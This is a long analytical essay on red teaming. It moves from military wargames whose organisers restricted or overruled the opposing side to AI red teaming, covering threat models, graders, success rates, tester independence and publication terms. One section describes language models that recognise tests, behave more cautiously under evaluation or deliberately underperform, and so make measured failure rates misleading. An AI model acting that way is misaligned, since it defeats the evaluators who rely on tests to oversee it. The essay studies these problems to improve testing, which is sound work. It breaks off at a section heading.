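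By the same method, a single blue victory raises the chance only from 80 to about 88 per cent. A sponsor who treats one victory as validation but dismisses one defeat as an unlucky sample gives more weight to the weaker evidence. The three defeats must also be independent of each other. If all three games use the same faulty table of missile hits, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

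Such faults are common enough that blue's complaints are worth investigating. Rubel recalls a large game among students from the armed forces' war colleges, in which the blue air commanders kept objecting to their results. After much digging, the staff found that the commanders were right, because the computer model gave American tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. That part of the program dated from before the aircraft had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had updated it.

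Players can also exploit a fault in a game. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computerised training game with his radars off. The game normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way, so he waited for the switch, turned on his radars and fired at the incoming strike. No real ship could use this weakness in the program. If a red player wins this way, control should throw out the result and explain why.

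Red players also have their own interests. A commander known for beating blue may put that reputation at risk by reporting that a plan looks sound. Weuve and colleagues warn that controllers who play red may start "playing to win" and forget that they work for control. According to the Board, the Air Force's red team counts it as a success when its data changes a weapon's development or purchase. This is a sensible way to discourage reports that nobody uses, but it may also encourage a team to exaggerate, because a finding that everything is fine rarely changes a programme.

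Finally, a sponsor may believe a result and still be unable to act on it. Haffa and Patton note that a new system that impresses in a game is unlikely to survive if it doesn't fit the existing forces and budget, unless a top leader champions it. Early Air Force games on unmanned aircraft and space weapons probably affected long-range planning less than their designers hoped, because the service had already planned its spending.

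### The Sigma games on Vietnam, 1964

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon held a series of games, called Sigma, about American involvement in Southeast Asia. Senior officials took part and the results were discouraging, but the United States escalated the war anyway.

The Hoover Institution's archive record *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes the first game of 1964, which the Joint War Games Agency ran from 6 to 9 April to test American strategies for escalating the conflict. Three teams of about 15 people, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, made two moves each. Umpires decided outcomes by judgement, and nothing in the record suggests that control restricted the opposing side or reversed its successes.

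McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, accepted an invitation to the April game. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (1964), he also assigned Michael Forrestal of his staff to the Yellow Team, one of the three sides. His acceptance doesn't prove that he sat through the game, and most of the April players were working-level officers. The more senior officials joined the year's second game, Sigma II-64. According to the Hoover Institution, participants across the series included Bundy, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

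The games tested whether the United States could bomb the Viet Cong into submission, limit the ground war and its own losses, and keep the conflict from spreading. They found that it could do none of the three, according to a summary of the series in War on the Rocks. In March 1965 the United States began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and landed marines at Da Nang.

The Hoover Institution says that the games accurately predicted the dates of both events. Both were American decisions that some of the people in the games were helping to plan, so the forecast about the other side, which kept fighting despite the bombs, was more valuable.

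Harold Ford, who wrote a history of the period for the CIA, concluded that policymakers ignored games and intelligence estimates that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing the North. His account shows the agency's own analysts in a good light, so it isn't entirely disinterested. But he also explains that the policymakers did this because the situation in Saigon was getting worse and they were convinced that their plans offered the only hope of preventing a collapse of morale in South Vietnam.

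A game that showed Hanoi enduring the bombing would not necessarily have answered that argument. An official could accept that bombing would fail to stop the North and still think it would keep the South fighting for another year. In a later interview, the Hoover Institution asked its wargaming specialist Jacquelyn Schneider why officials had persisted after years of games had indicated that there were "no good outcomes". A game about escalation can show that every form of it ends badly, but it cannot show that withdrawal would end better. Officials needed that comparison, and its absence may partly explain why they persisted.

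Some officials did not believe the result. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the State Department's senior official for East Asia, reportedly thought the conclusion too harsh. He could have held that view in good faith, since the outcome depended on what a few umpires thought Hanoi would do. A CIA officer, by contrast, wrote that many participants in the April game had too readily assumed that attacks on the North would weaken its support for the war and lead it to call off the Viet Cong. If he was right, some players accepted the policy's main assumption before the game and still accepted it afterward.

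Unlike the Japanese staff before Midway, the organisers of the Sigma games do not appear to have altered the outcome. The problem was that no official had to respond to it, so the President's advisers could play, disagree and leave without writing down which of the game's assumptions they rejected.

### A test for a restriction

Umpires sometimes have to overrule a result. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, accepts this when it corrects a gross error or lets the game meet another legitimate objective, provided the umpires document the change and the reason for it. He adds that failing to record the change often does more harm than the change itself. Four questions, based partly on his conditions, help separate a harmless restriction from one that spoils the evidence.

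1. Did the organisers declare the restriction before play began?
2. Does it bear on the question that the sponsor asked?
3. Did somebody record it, with the reason?
4. Do the conclusions leave out whatever the restriction affected?

Declaring restrictions in advance makes it harder to invent a rule to reverse a defeat, but nobody can declare a software fault before finding it. The second question determines how much the others matter. If a game about mountain warfare bars red from using submarines, it makes little difference who wrote that down. The fourth question matters most to readers of the report, who can't correct for a restriction if the conclusions don't account for it.

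Suppose a headquarters wants to know how fast its staff can reroute supplies when an enemy closes a port. A month before the game, control announces that red may not attack the computer network, because the staff will be using it for real work during play. Red closes two ports, and the staff reroutes the supplies in nine hours. The restriction matters because a network failure would slow the staff down. But the report explains the restriction and gives nine hours as the time with a working network, so its conclusion is sound and the sponsor knows what to test next.

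In a second invented game, an army wants to know whether a brigade with new drones can hold a river crossing for five days. On the second day, red's artillery destroys the vehicles from which the brigade controls its drones. The controllers restore the vehicles and remove the artillery, because 3,000 soldiers still have three days of training to do, and they note this in their log. The final report says that the brigade held the crossing for five days and recommends buying the drones.

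Control had a good reason to continue, and it kept a record. But the restriction came after a defeat and removed the weapon that had exposed the concept's weakness, and the organisers ignored it in their conclusion. They could repair most of the damage by changing one sentence to say that the brigade lost its drones to artillery on the second day and held the crossing for the other three days against an enemy without artillery. The buyer would then know to ask how to protect the control vehicles, though the result would not prove the drones useless.

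Real restrictions often pass the test on some points and fail it on others. In *Red Teaming*, Sandoz (2001) describes an American experiment of 1999 and 2000 on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers, and lists the restrictions on the red team, which he led. For example, red could not use its air defences aggressively, because shooting down blue's aircraft would have kept the staff from learning how well blue managed its sensors and chose its targets. The limit was fair for that question, as long as nobody concluded that the aircraft would survive in a war.

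Red was also not allowed to launch missiles from towns or forests. Sandoz gives no specific reason for this rule, but it matters because launchers are easier to find in the open. He reports that blue's sensors performed worse when red staged more of its operations from towns, fired in salvoes and practised deception. The experiment's results are therefore better evidence about open terrain than about terrain where an enemy can hide.

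### The submarine security programme

The US Navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its own missile submarines had run for about thirty years when the Defense Science Board cited it as a success in 2003. It began by looking for ways the Soviet Union might threaten the submarines. In the mid-1980s it turned to assessing the intelligence agencies' findings, and it later took on terrorism and the security of submarines in port. Its standard during the Cold War was that a submarine had to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear attack, but planners later thought in days or months.

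The Board attributed much of the programme's long life to a few steady principles. The programme had a widely accepted national purpose, stable funding, very able staff and access to the details of the submarines. It was free to criticise, and it answered directly to a senior official outside the management of the submarine programme who could order corrections. This reporting line addresses a weakness in the airport, cyber and Vietnam cases, where findings reached people who could set them aside or had no duty to act.

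Unlike most red teams, the programme also had a second customer who gained from its success. A method that could find an American submarine might also find a Soviet one, so the Navy's own submarine hunters could use discoveries that were bad news for another part of the Navy.

The programme's questions were also easier to settle. It asked what physics and real operations would allow, and it is easier to test by measurement whether a sensor can detect a submarine than whether Hanoi will give in. The Board names no specific weakness that the programme found or the Navy fixed, presumably because the details are secret. Thirty years of funding is good evidence that the Navy valued the work, but weaker evidence that it made the submarines safer.

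Managers of American missile defence had also used red teams for almost two decades. Some of those teams designed devices that an enemy might use to get past the defences. The managers generally used these threats to evaluate the system rather than to guide its design, and the Board found that they tended to have little effect on the programme. It also could not tell whether the young engineers who built working devices from commercial parts had much influence. The system's designers had no obligation to respond to a red team's work, even when it succeeded technically. Teams that needed a constant exchange of information with blue were difficult to sustain, despite good intentions.

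### How well the remedies work

The usual first remedy is a senior protector, or "top cover". The submarine programme is evidence for it, and the Board's witnesses from another Pentagon red team said success depended on support from the top. But a protector can guarantee only a serious hearing. The commander who promised free play in Millennium Challenge 2002 later had the ships refloated, and some of the most powerful people in Washington played in the Sigma games. A protector is most useful when the red team's findings don't threaten the protector's own plans, which is why the submarine programme's official sat outside the line of management.

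Independence helps for the same reason, but the Board asks for it together with accountability, so that the red team stays relevant and keeps confidences. The 2017 working group wants an outside board to review a game's assumptions, design and analysis, and independent monitors to watch the play. It also recommends that sponsors play on the red team and never lead blue or act as umpires. Putting sponsors on the red team costs little and is attractive because a sponsor who has personally found a way to beat the concept will struggle to call the result unrealistic. The group bases these proposals on professional judgement rather than a comparison of games with and without them.

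Rubel went further and suggested that the Defense Department, or Congress if necessary, create a "wargaming inspector general" to observe major games and report on them. He doubted that anything else could stop sponsors from controlling the results while large contracts and careers were at stake. Inspectors general established important facts about the airport tests and the guards at Y-12, but only after somebody had complained or become suspicious. An inspector who attended every large game would see the restrictions as they happened.

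Involving red early gives blue time to change a plan before changes become expensive. In the missile-launcher experiment, the two sides first held "transparent" games, in which one team explained its moves aloud while the other listened and revised its own ideas, and then the teams swapped roles. During the later trials, blue developed new tactics in response to red's. Sandoz reports this as a success, but he led the red team, and the experiment had no comparison group. The Board gives similar advice, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Theodore Gold directed the programme that ran the experiment and later co-chaired the Board's task force. Sandoz and the Board both warn that a strong red team can kill a promising idea if it attacks too soon. A reasonable compromise is to let red criticise an early idea freely but delay any decision to drop it until blue has had a chance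 to respond.

A written record is the remedy with the strongest case for the effort it takes. Downes-Martin, Hanson, and Weuve and colleagues all ask for one, and it needs no new organisation. Van Riper's report is the strongest practical evidence, because readers can still use his list of restrictions to judge which results of the 2002 event to trust. It also shows the remedy's limit, because by his account the senior leaders who received copies did not respond. A record would be more useful if the sponsor had to add a reply to each main finding, saying whether to accept, retest or reject it, and why. Officials replying this way after the Sigma games would have had to say whether they expected bombing to make Hanoi yield or wanted it for the sake of morale in Saigon.

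Publishing a game's results lets people whom the sponsor does not pay examine them, as with the open games about Taiwan. But players may become cautious if they expect the public to read their decisions, some findings would help an enemy, and a red team that publishes against the sponsor's wishes may not be invited back. Haffa and Patton propose narrower scrutiny, with each service's war college examining the results of the other services' games. The Air Force would have few reasons to protect a naval concept, and its officers could see material that the public cannot. Rivalry between the services might make some of the criticism unfair, but the Navy could answer it, and both sides would then have to explain their assumptions.

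## What AI red teaming took from the military and what it changed

Red teaming spread from the armed forces to computer security and then to AI companies, and its aim changed along the way. Most AI red-teamers try to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as abuse, private data or dangerous instructions, rather than trying to defeat a plan. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to reply to a user's typed input, called a prompt.

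### From classified systems to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming's move into computing to the US National Security Agency, which began using red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems. Other organisations later hired specialists, often called "tiger teams", for similar work. After September 2001 the US government also invested in red teams that act as critics. The CIA created a unit called Red Cell, and the Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learn to challenge assumptions.

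AI developers borrowed mainly from computer security. In 2018, researchers studying malicious uses of AI urged them to do so, noting that systematic testing of working AI systems had only just begun. The researchers could not say what the history of red-team exercises could teach, whether an exercise could find most of the serious weaknesses or there was too much to attack, or who should run the exercises.

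The practice spread before anyone had settled these questions. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe several early exercises. Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that summer over 2,000 volunteers tested large models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In October President Biden issued an executive order, since rescinded, that made red teaming part of federal oversight of AI.

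By then many people used the term mainly for attacks through prompts. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that such attacks are closer to stress-testing software than to the red teaming of computer networks. The narrow meaning also leaves out AI systems that don't work with language. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cyber-security agency, CISA, likewise treats the practice as a kind of software testing, a field with more than forty years of experience.

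Later work has answered some of the 2018 questions better than others. One was whether an exercise could find most of the serious weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues concluded in 2024 that each exercise they studied had covered only a limited set of weaknesses, so none could guarantee safety. They also found no agreement on who should do the testing.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest answer to the 2018 question about the lessons of earlier exercises. It draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the AI papers reported a preparatory stage in which the two sides agreed on goals and rules, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Authors may leave out steps that their teams took, so this is better evidence that the two groups don't read each other's work than of how either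 group operates. Sinha and colleagues also draw their lessons from computer security. Majumdar and colleagues recount the military history but don't examine how the organisers of any wargame restricted or overruled red, so the 2018 question remains largely open on that subject.

### An exercise from threat model to report

In an invented example, a shop is about to put an AI assistant on its website. The assistant can look up orders, and its developer wants to know whether one customer could get it to reveal another customer's address.

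The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into three parts. The success criterion defines a successful attack, here any reply that contains another customer's address. The goal distribution sets out what attackers ask for and how often. The conditions cover what attackers know and can do. In this case they have an ordinary customer account and cannot see the assistant's code.

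Next, the developer and the red team agree on rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues want these rules to specify the scope of the test, the limits on the testers, their legal protection and when they may publish. The shop's developer fills a test database with invented customers and tells the team to stop if it reaches a real customer.

The choice of testers affects what they find. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, the teams were selected experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models. Crowds had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

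Testers also need instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. In a 2025 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, named an area of risk and divided it into categories. A 2026 exercise by Gray Swan, an AI security company, also told participants what they must not do. Other organisers did not define what counted as a harmful reply.

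To test how much the wording of instructions matters, the researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions. The researchers tried every attack on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Very general and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that explicitly defined the harm did worse.

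The finding about detail is the firmest, because the researchers varied detail directly. The effect of the examples and definitions is hard to isolate, because they came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were also AI models, and human testers might react differently to the same words. Still, the experiment suggests that a brief can limit a red team much as a ban on certain moves limits an opposing force. A team told to look for addresses may never try for card numbers, even if no controller overrules it.

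Suppose the shop's red team makes 2,000 attempts. A second model grades the replies and flags 14. A person reads all 14 and finds that five contain only the customer's own address, which leaves nine real failures, or 0.45 per cent of attempts. The person also reads a sample of the other replies, in case the grader missed any failures.

The report should contain more than that percentage. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues asked for the resources used, the criteria for success, the repairs, the other tests of the same model, and any significant risks that the team knowingly left alone. Two years later Feffer and other colleagues also asked for the team's instructions, saying the results can't be interpreted without them. Some organisations publish their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Withholding instructions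 is reasonable when they would teach someone an attack, but the shop could safely publish most of its own.

### One enemy or millions of users

An opposing force usually represents one enemy with one aim, whereas an AI red team represents everyone who might use the product. Gillespie and colleagues point out that users can prompt harmful replies by accident as well as on purpose. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), testers tend to picture the threat as a malicious person or an unexpected question. But if a parent accidentally misspells a medicine's name when asking about a child's dose, a wrong answer could do far more harm than an insult that a prankster spent an hour trying to get.

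The range of users also changes what counts as a realistic attack. Blue can fairly reject a red move that no actual enemy would make, but a developer with millions of users can rarely be sure that nobody will type a particular sentence. The developer has a better objection when an attack breaks its rule but makes nobody much more dangerous, because the reply adds little to what people can already find. Sinha and colleagues cite the criticism that some researchers work hard to extract information that a web search would provide.

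The defending side also adapts differently. A blue commander who loses ships in the strait will take another route or send aircraft ahead. In a typical AI test, the model stays the same throughout. It may answer the same prompt in different ways, because most language models choose their words partly at random, but earlier attacks don't make it harder to beat. The developers adapt the defense, usually between rounds of testing.

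AI tests are much easier to repeat than wargames because the target is fixed. A team can run one attack a thousand times against an identical model, whereas a wargame director would need a new commander, who had not seen the plan, for each run. But testing the model alone reveals little about the whole defence. Once the shop's assistant is in service, staff may notice a suspicious account, block it and repair the fault, and only an exercise that includes those staff can show how quickly they react. After a repair, the old results apply only in part because the target has changed.

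### Umpires and graders

A wargame umpire decides what would have happened if the missiles had been real. An AI grader has the easier job of deciding whether a reply the model gave counts as a failure. The reply is saved, so other people can check the grader's decision later. Nobody can now check how the umpires in the wargames before Midway converted dice rolls into bomb hits.

The grader can still be wrong, whether it is a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the grader's verdict from the true criterion, such as an expert's judgement of whether the reply breaks the developer's policy. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful replies in 1,000. The grader catches 18 of them (90 per cent) and wrongly flags about 29 of the 980 harmless ones (3 per cent). The measured failure rate is then 4.7 per cent, when the true rate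 is 2 per cent. A second model that never gives a harmful reply would score 3 per cent with the same grader, so a reader would conclude that both models gave harmful replies and that the first did so only about one and a half times as often.

An accurate grader doesn't help if the criterion is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that rule perfectly, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

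Anthropic's early crowdworkers both attacked the model and assessed its replies, according to Gillespie and colleagues. The equivalent in a wargame would be the red commander umpiring the battle. Using the same people for both jobs is a cheap way to get a first impression, and testers know what they were trying to get from the model, but someone else should check a sample of their ratings before anyone relies on the totals.

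### What a success rate can show

A wargame usually ends with an outcome, such as the capture of a port. AI red-team exercises increasingly end with an attack success rate, the share of attacks the grader counted as successful, which allows calculations that the outcome of a single wargame does not.

If a failure has a probability of 0.001 per attempt, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that it will not appear in 1,000 independent attempts. If users make a million similar attempts a day, they will see it about 1,000 times a day.

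A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For 300 attempts, the rule of thumb used earlier for the bombers at Midway gives a limit of 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate near 1 per cent, which would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

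These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will do. Three hundred versions of one question may provide little more evidence than one, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. A team that tries only crude attacks also learns little about skilled ones, however many attempts it makes.

Two teams can also count the same behaviour differently. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1 per cent chance of complying with any request each time it is tried. The second always complies with one of the requests and never with the others. A team that tries each request once will find that both models fail on about one request in 100. A team that tries each request 100 times, and counts it as successful if any attempt works, will find that the first model fails on about 63 requests and the second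 still fails on one. Both counts are valid, but the first estimates how often an attacker succeeds with a single try, and the second how often an attacker succeeds with repeated tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that published studies often compare rates like these as though they measured the same thing. They liken this to calling a new medicine better because more patients survived for two years on it than survived for three years on the old one. If one developer reports a success rate of 40 per cent and another reports 65 per cent, a buyer cannot tell which model is safer without knowing the requests, the number of tries and the grader.

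A plain success rate also gives every failure the same weight, whether it is an insult or a working recipe for a poison. A wargame's umpires, by contrast, work out how each hit affects the campaign. Developers can avoid equal weighting by reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm, but they still need someone to estimate what a user would do with the model's reply.

### "Security theater"

In a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues argued that public talk of red teaming as an answer to every AI risk "verges on security theater", a mere show of safety. They found no agreed definition, no standard for reports and little explanation of how developers fixed the faults that red teaming exposed. All six exercises they studied uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

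Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm involved. Of these, 69 dealt with harms people disagree about, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with harms almost everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information. They considered this a poor use of effort, but people who disagree about where hate speech begins can still agree that the worst of it does damage.

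Their own evidence suggests that red teaming is more than a show. In all six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Releasing a model after finding faults may also be sound if the developer can repair them. The six cases all date from 2023 or earlier and come from public accounts, so they can't establish what companies do in private or today. Gillespie and colleagues add a commercial reason to take red teaming seriously, since business customers want AI products that behave predictably, and the first company to supply them could capture the market.

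The charge is fairest when a company announces only that a red team has tested its product. Feffer and colleagues accepted that industry might be using red teaming well in private, but complained that regulators and the public had no way to tell.

### A return to criticising the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to question plans as well as outputs. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to a search for faults in finished models. They propose that a team with varied expertise examine each of seven stages in a system's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement it would check what happens to stored data and to users who depend on the system.

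In the shop example, such a team might ask why the assistant needs to see addresses. If the developer then removes that access, no prompt can extract an address, and the 2,000 attempts become unnecessary. A team that tests only the finished assistant would probably report nine bad replies and leave the developer to block them one by one.

Others have made similar proposals. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that proposes involving the public in red teaming and looking beyond technical stress tests. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides on applying safety engineering to AI, has the red team look for the most harmful behaviour it can cause in the whole system rather than ways around particular controls. The blue team then designs the system to prevent that behaviour rather than work through a list of required controls.

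The historical part of the argument is weaker. Majumdar and colleagues begin their own account with the Prussian wargame, so playing an adversary is at least as old as the criticism they want to restore. Armed forces also don't always practise that criticism. Gerber (2026) writes in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that the US military spends billions on predicting its adversaries and almost nothing on testing whether its own plans make sense.

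The main practical objection is that a team responsible for every stage may become hard to distinguish from good management. Such a team also produces arguments, which an executive can dismiss more easily than a transcript of the assistant giving out an address. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their proposal needs organisational changes and tools that do not yet exist, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is partly random. A reasonable answer is to use both approaches, because a critic can identify a doubtful design early and an attacker can later show whether the doubt was justified.

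### AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues propose merging AI red teams with cyber red teams. Most AI products consist of a model inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker uses whichever part is weakest. If an online shop's customer database has a guessable password, a thief can take every address without using the shop's AI assistant. A team that tests only the model will miss the weak password, and a cyber team that knows nothing about language models will miss the assistant's bad replies.

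They also think AI red teams would benefit from the established methods of cyber red teams, which base their attacks on the goals and abilities of particular kinds of attacker and follow set procedures for disclosing faults.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers see AI as different in kind from other software and think it needs its own disclosure centres and rewards for finding faults. These researchers also argue that borrowed procedures could impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI. They also answer the point that many known weaknesses of AI models can't be completely fixed, noting that computer security has managed such faults before by blocking particular attacks and adding other layers of defence. One example is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors.

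This reply works well for theft and sabotage but less well for the parent who misspells a medicine's name, because in that case no attacker is choosing the easiest path. Sinha and colleagues recognise that cyber red teams have mostly dealt with harm to organisations, and advise them to consult psychologists and other specialists about harm to people. On that subject, cyber teams have to learn as much from AI red teams as they teach them. Mature procedures also don't guarantee repairs. Some of the findings of the US Defense Department's cyber teams never reached the people who could fix the faults.

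The academic dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on both the "security theater" paper and the proposal to merge the two fields, so the proposal is partly their own response to the first paper. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from computer security. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start. A developer about to release a product needs someone to attack all of it, while one still deciding what to build would get more from a critic.

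### When the model can recognise a test

All the calculations above assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. This may be false if the test contains signs that it is a test, such as an implausible company name or a request that resembles thousands of published test questions. The model doesn't need to be conscious to respond to these signs. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected laboratory test conditions, and a language model could likewise have learned to reply more cautiously to prompts that look like tests.

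The result resembles the exercise at Y-12 in which guards had seen the attack plans. Suppose a model fails 2 per cent of the time in ordinary use, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never fails a test it recognises. In 1,000 tests, it would fail about two of the 100 it does not recognise, and the developer would report a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. With 10,000 tests, the developer would find about 20 failures and report the same rate with more confidence.

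Clean results are also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model passes all 300 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them, only about 30 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The developer may not know how many tests the model recognised, and can't calculate the corrected limit without that number.

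A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. If it has learned to play along with fiction, it may agree to blow up an obviously invented factory but refuse a similar request about a real one. But if a tester obtains a working recipe for a poison, the developer has a problem whether or not the model treated the exchange as a test, because a criminal could imitate the tester. Behaviour in an obvious test is much weaker evidence of what the model would do unprompted with access to a company's accounts.

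That second worry changes the role of the tested system. In most AI red teaming, the model is the fixed target of a hostile user. Sinha and colleagues, comparing the problem to the threat from a disloyal employee, note that when people fear the system will act against its developers' intentions, they treat the software itself as the adversary. The red team then has to set up situations in which the system might reveal itself as an enemy, rather than play the enemy itself. The test can fail simply because the situation looks staged to the system.

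Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use, with private details removed. They can also run the same task in an obviously artificial form and a realistic one. If the model fails in 0.2 per cent of the artificial versions and 2 per cent of the realistic ones, its behaviour probably depends on the setting. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

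Safety limits how realistic the tests can be. A tester can't let a model empty a real bank account to see whether it would, just as guards at a nuclear site can't fire real bullets in an exercise, so there will usually be some difference for a model to detect. The comparison with a disloyal employee suggests that testers should also restrict what a model can do and check what it has done. Banks interview their cashiers, but they also limit how much money each one can move and count the tills at night.

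## What happens to AI red-team findings

A developer that learns of a fault in an AI model can repair it, release the model anyway or hold the model back. The developer has usually also chosen the testers, set their deadline and written the terms on which they may publish. The sponsor of a wargame has similar powers, but an AI developer also has competitors and a launch date, which make a finding harder to act on in the last week before launch.

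### Who hires the testers, and who may publish

Many red-teamers work for the company whose model they attack. Gillespie and colleagues note that these employees usually have secure jobs and understand the technology. But they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and non-disclosure agreements may prevent them from raising concerns in public. Companies often give outside experts free use of the model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Smaller developers may buy testing from specialist firms, which depend on their clients much as defence contractors do.

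OpenAI has published some of the terms on which outsiders test its models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent organisations that test a model by their own methods, reviewers who check OpenAI's methods, and specialists who try tasks from their own fields. Some testers of biological and computer-security risks received versions of a model without its usual safeguards. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. A tester who sees only the final answers may not notice that a model is deliberately doing badly because it has recognised a test.

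OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct reason to please the client, but assessors may still do so in the hope of another contract.

The terms on publication are stricter. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the sample contract requires them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports by the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. These reports show that testers can get approval, but not how often OpenAI has refused it or asked for changes, and a tester whose report OpenAI blocked might not be free to say so.

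The sample contract also treats a model's outputs as confidential for as long as the model is unreleased. If testers find a fault so serious that OpenAI never releases the model, their evidence could stay secret unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it. OpenAI can reasonably argue that an unreleased model can't harm customers and that the details may reveal trade secrets. But another developer may be building a model with the same fault, just as other air bases had the same weaknesses that the US military's cyber red teams kept confidential. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

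In one case OpenAI answered its critics point by point, which the officials in the Sigma games never had to do. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained them for harmful purposes to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside reviewers recommended changes to the method. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge its reasons.

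### "They want the blue team to win"

Few testers have described what happens to their findings inside a company. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did closely related work. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a fault in the basic design is hard to fix, and reporting it may delay the launch.

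One interviewee worked for an outside firm that tests other companies' AI systems. He recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should hold back and lose, to save trouble later. The blue team at a company being tested is the group of engineers who defend the system, and often they built it too.

Another outside tester had attacked weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied the AI system and generated entertaining false reports of weather disasters. At first the managers thought they could use the reports to promote the product on social media. Later the managers angrily ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. He said the defenders had no way to fix the underlying fault.

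Stopping an attack can be sensible. False disaster warnings could cause panic if they leaked, and a team that has shown it can reach the sensors doesn't need to keep doing so. The FAA also ended its baggage tests at Frankfurt early, but it then trained the screeners. In the tester's account of the sensor attack, by contrast, the managers were mainly concerned with who won.

A manager can also limit findings by setting a narrow task. At a social media company, one interviewee's team checked AI-written comments against a fixed list of keywords and did not discuss anything outside the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. Such tests are easy to score, but they miss dangerous replies that contain none of the listed words. A company can also have little use for findings that its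 regulator would not punish. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, on the theory that regulators would go after the worst offender.

Red-teamers also tended to have less standing than the people they were testing. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern can find the same fault as a senior engineer but is less able to insist on a fix. Most of the companies offered no psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output, which may help explain why some testers left.

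Ren and colleagues report the testers' side of these disputes, and they found some of their interviewees through other interviewees. Both accounts of pressure to let the blue team win came from outsourced testers, the only two in the study. Contractors may be especially exposed to such pressure, but two people are too few to establish that. Chinese regulation probably explains some of the keyword lists, while late testing and launch pressure are unlikely to be unique to China.

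Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, as the Defense Science Board wanted for military concepts. Their interviews suggest reporting to regulators as a second remedy. Two university researchers said that red-teamers in their position often reported findings directly to regulators, so a developer could not make a finding go away by ignoring it.

### The American exercise without a public report

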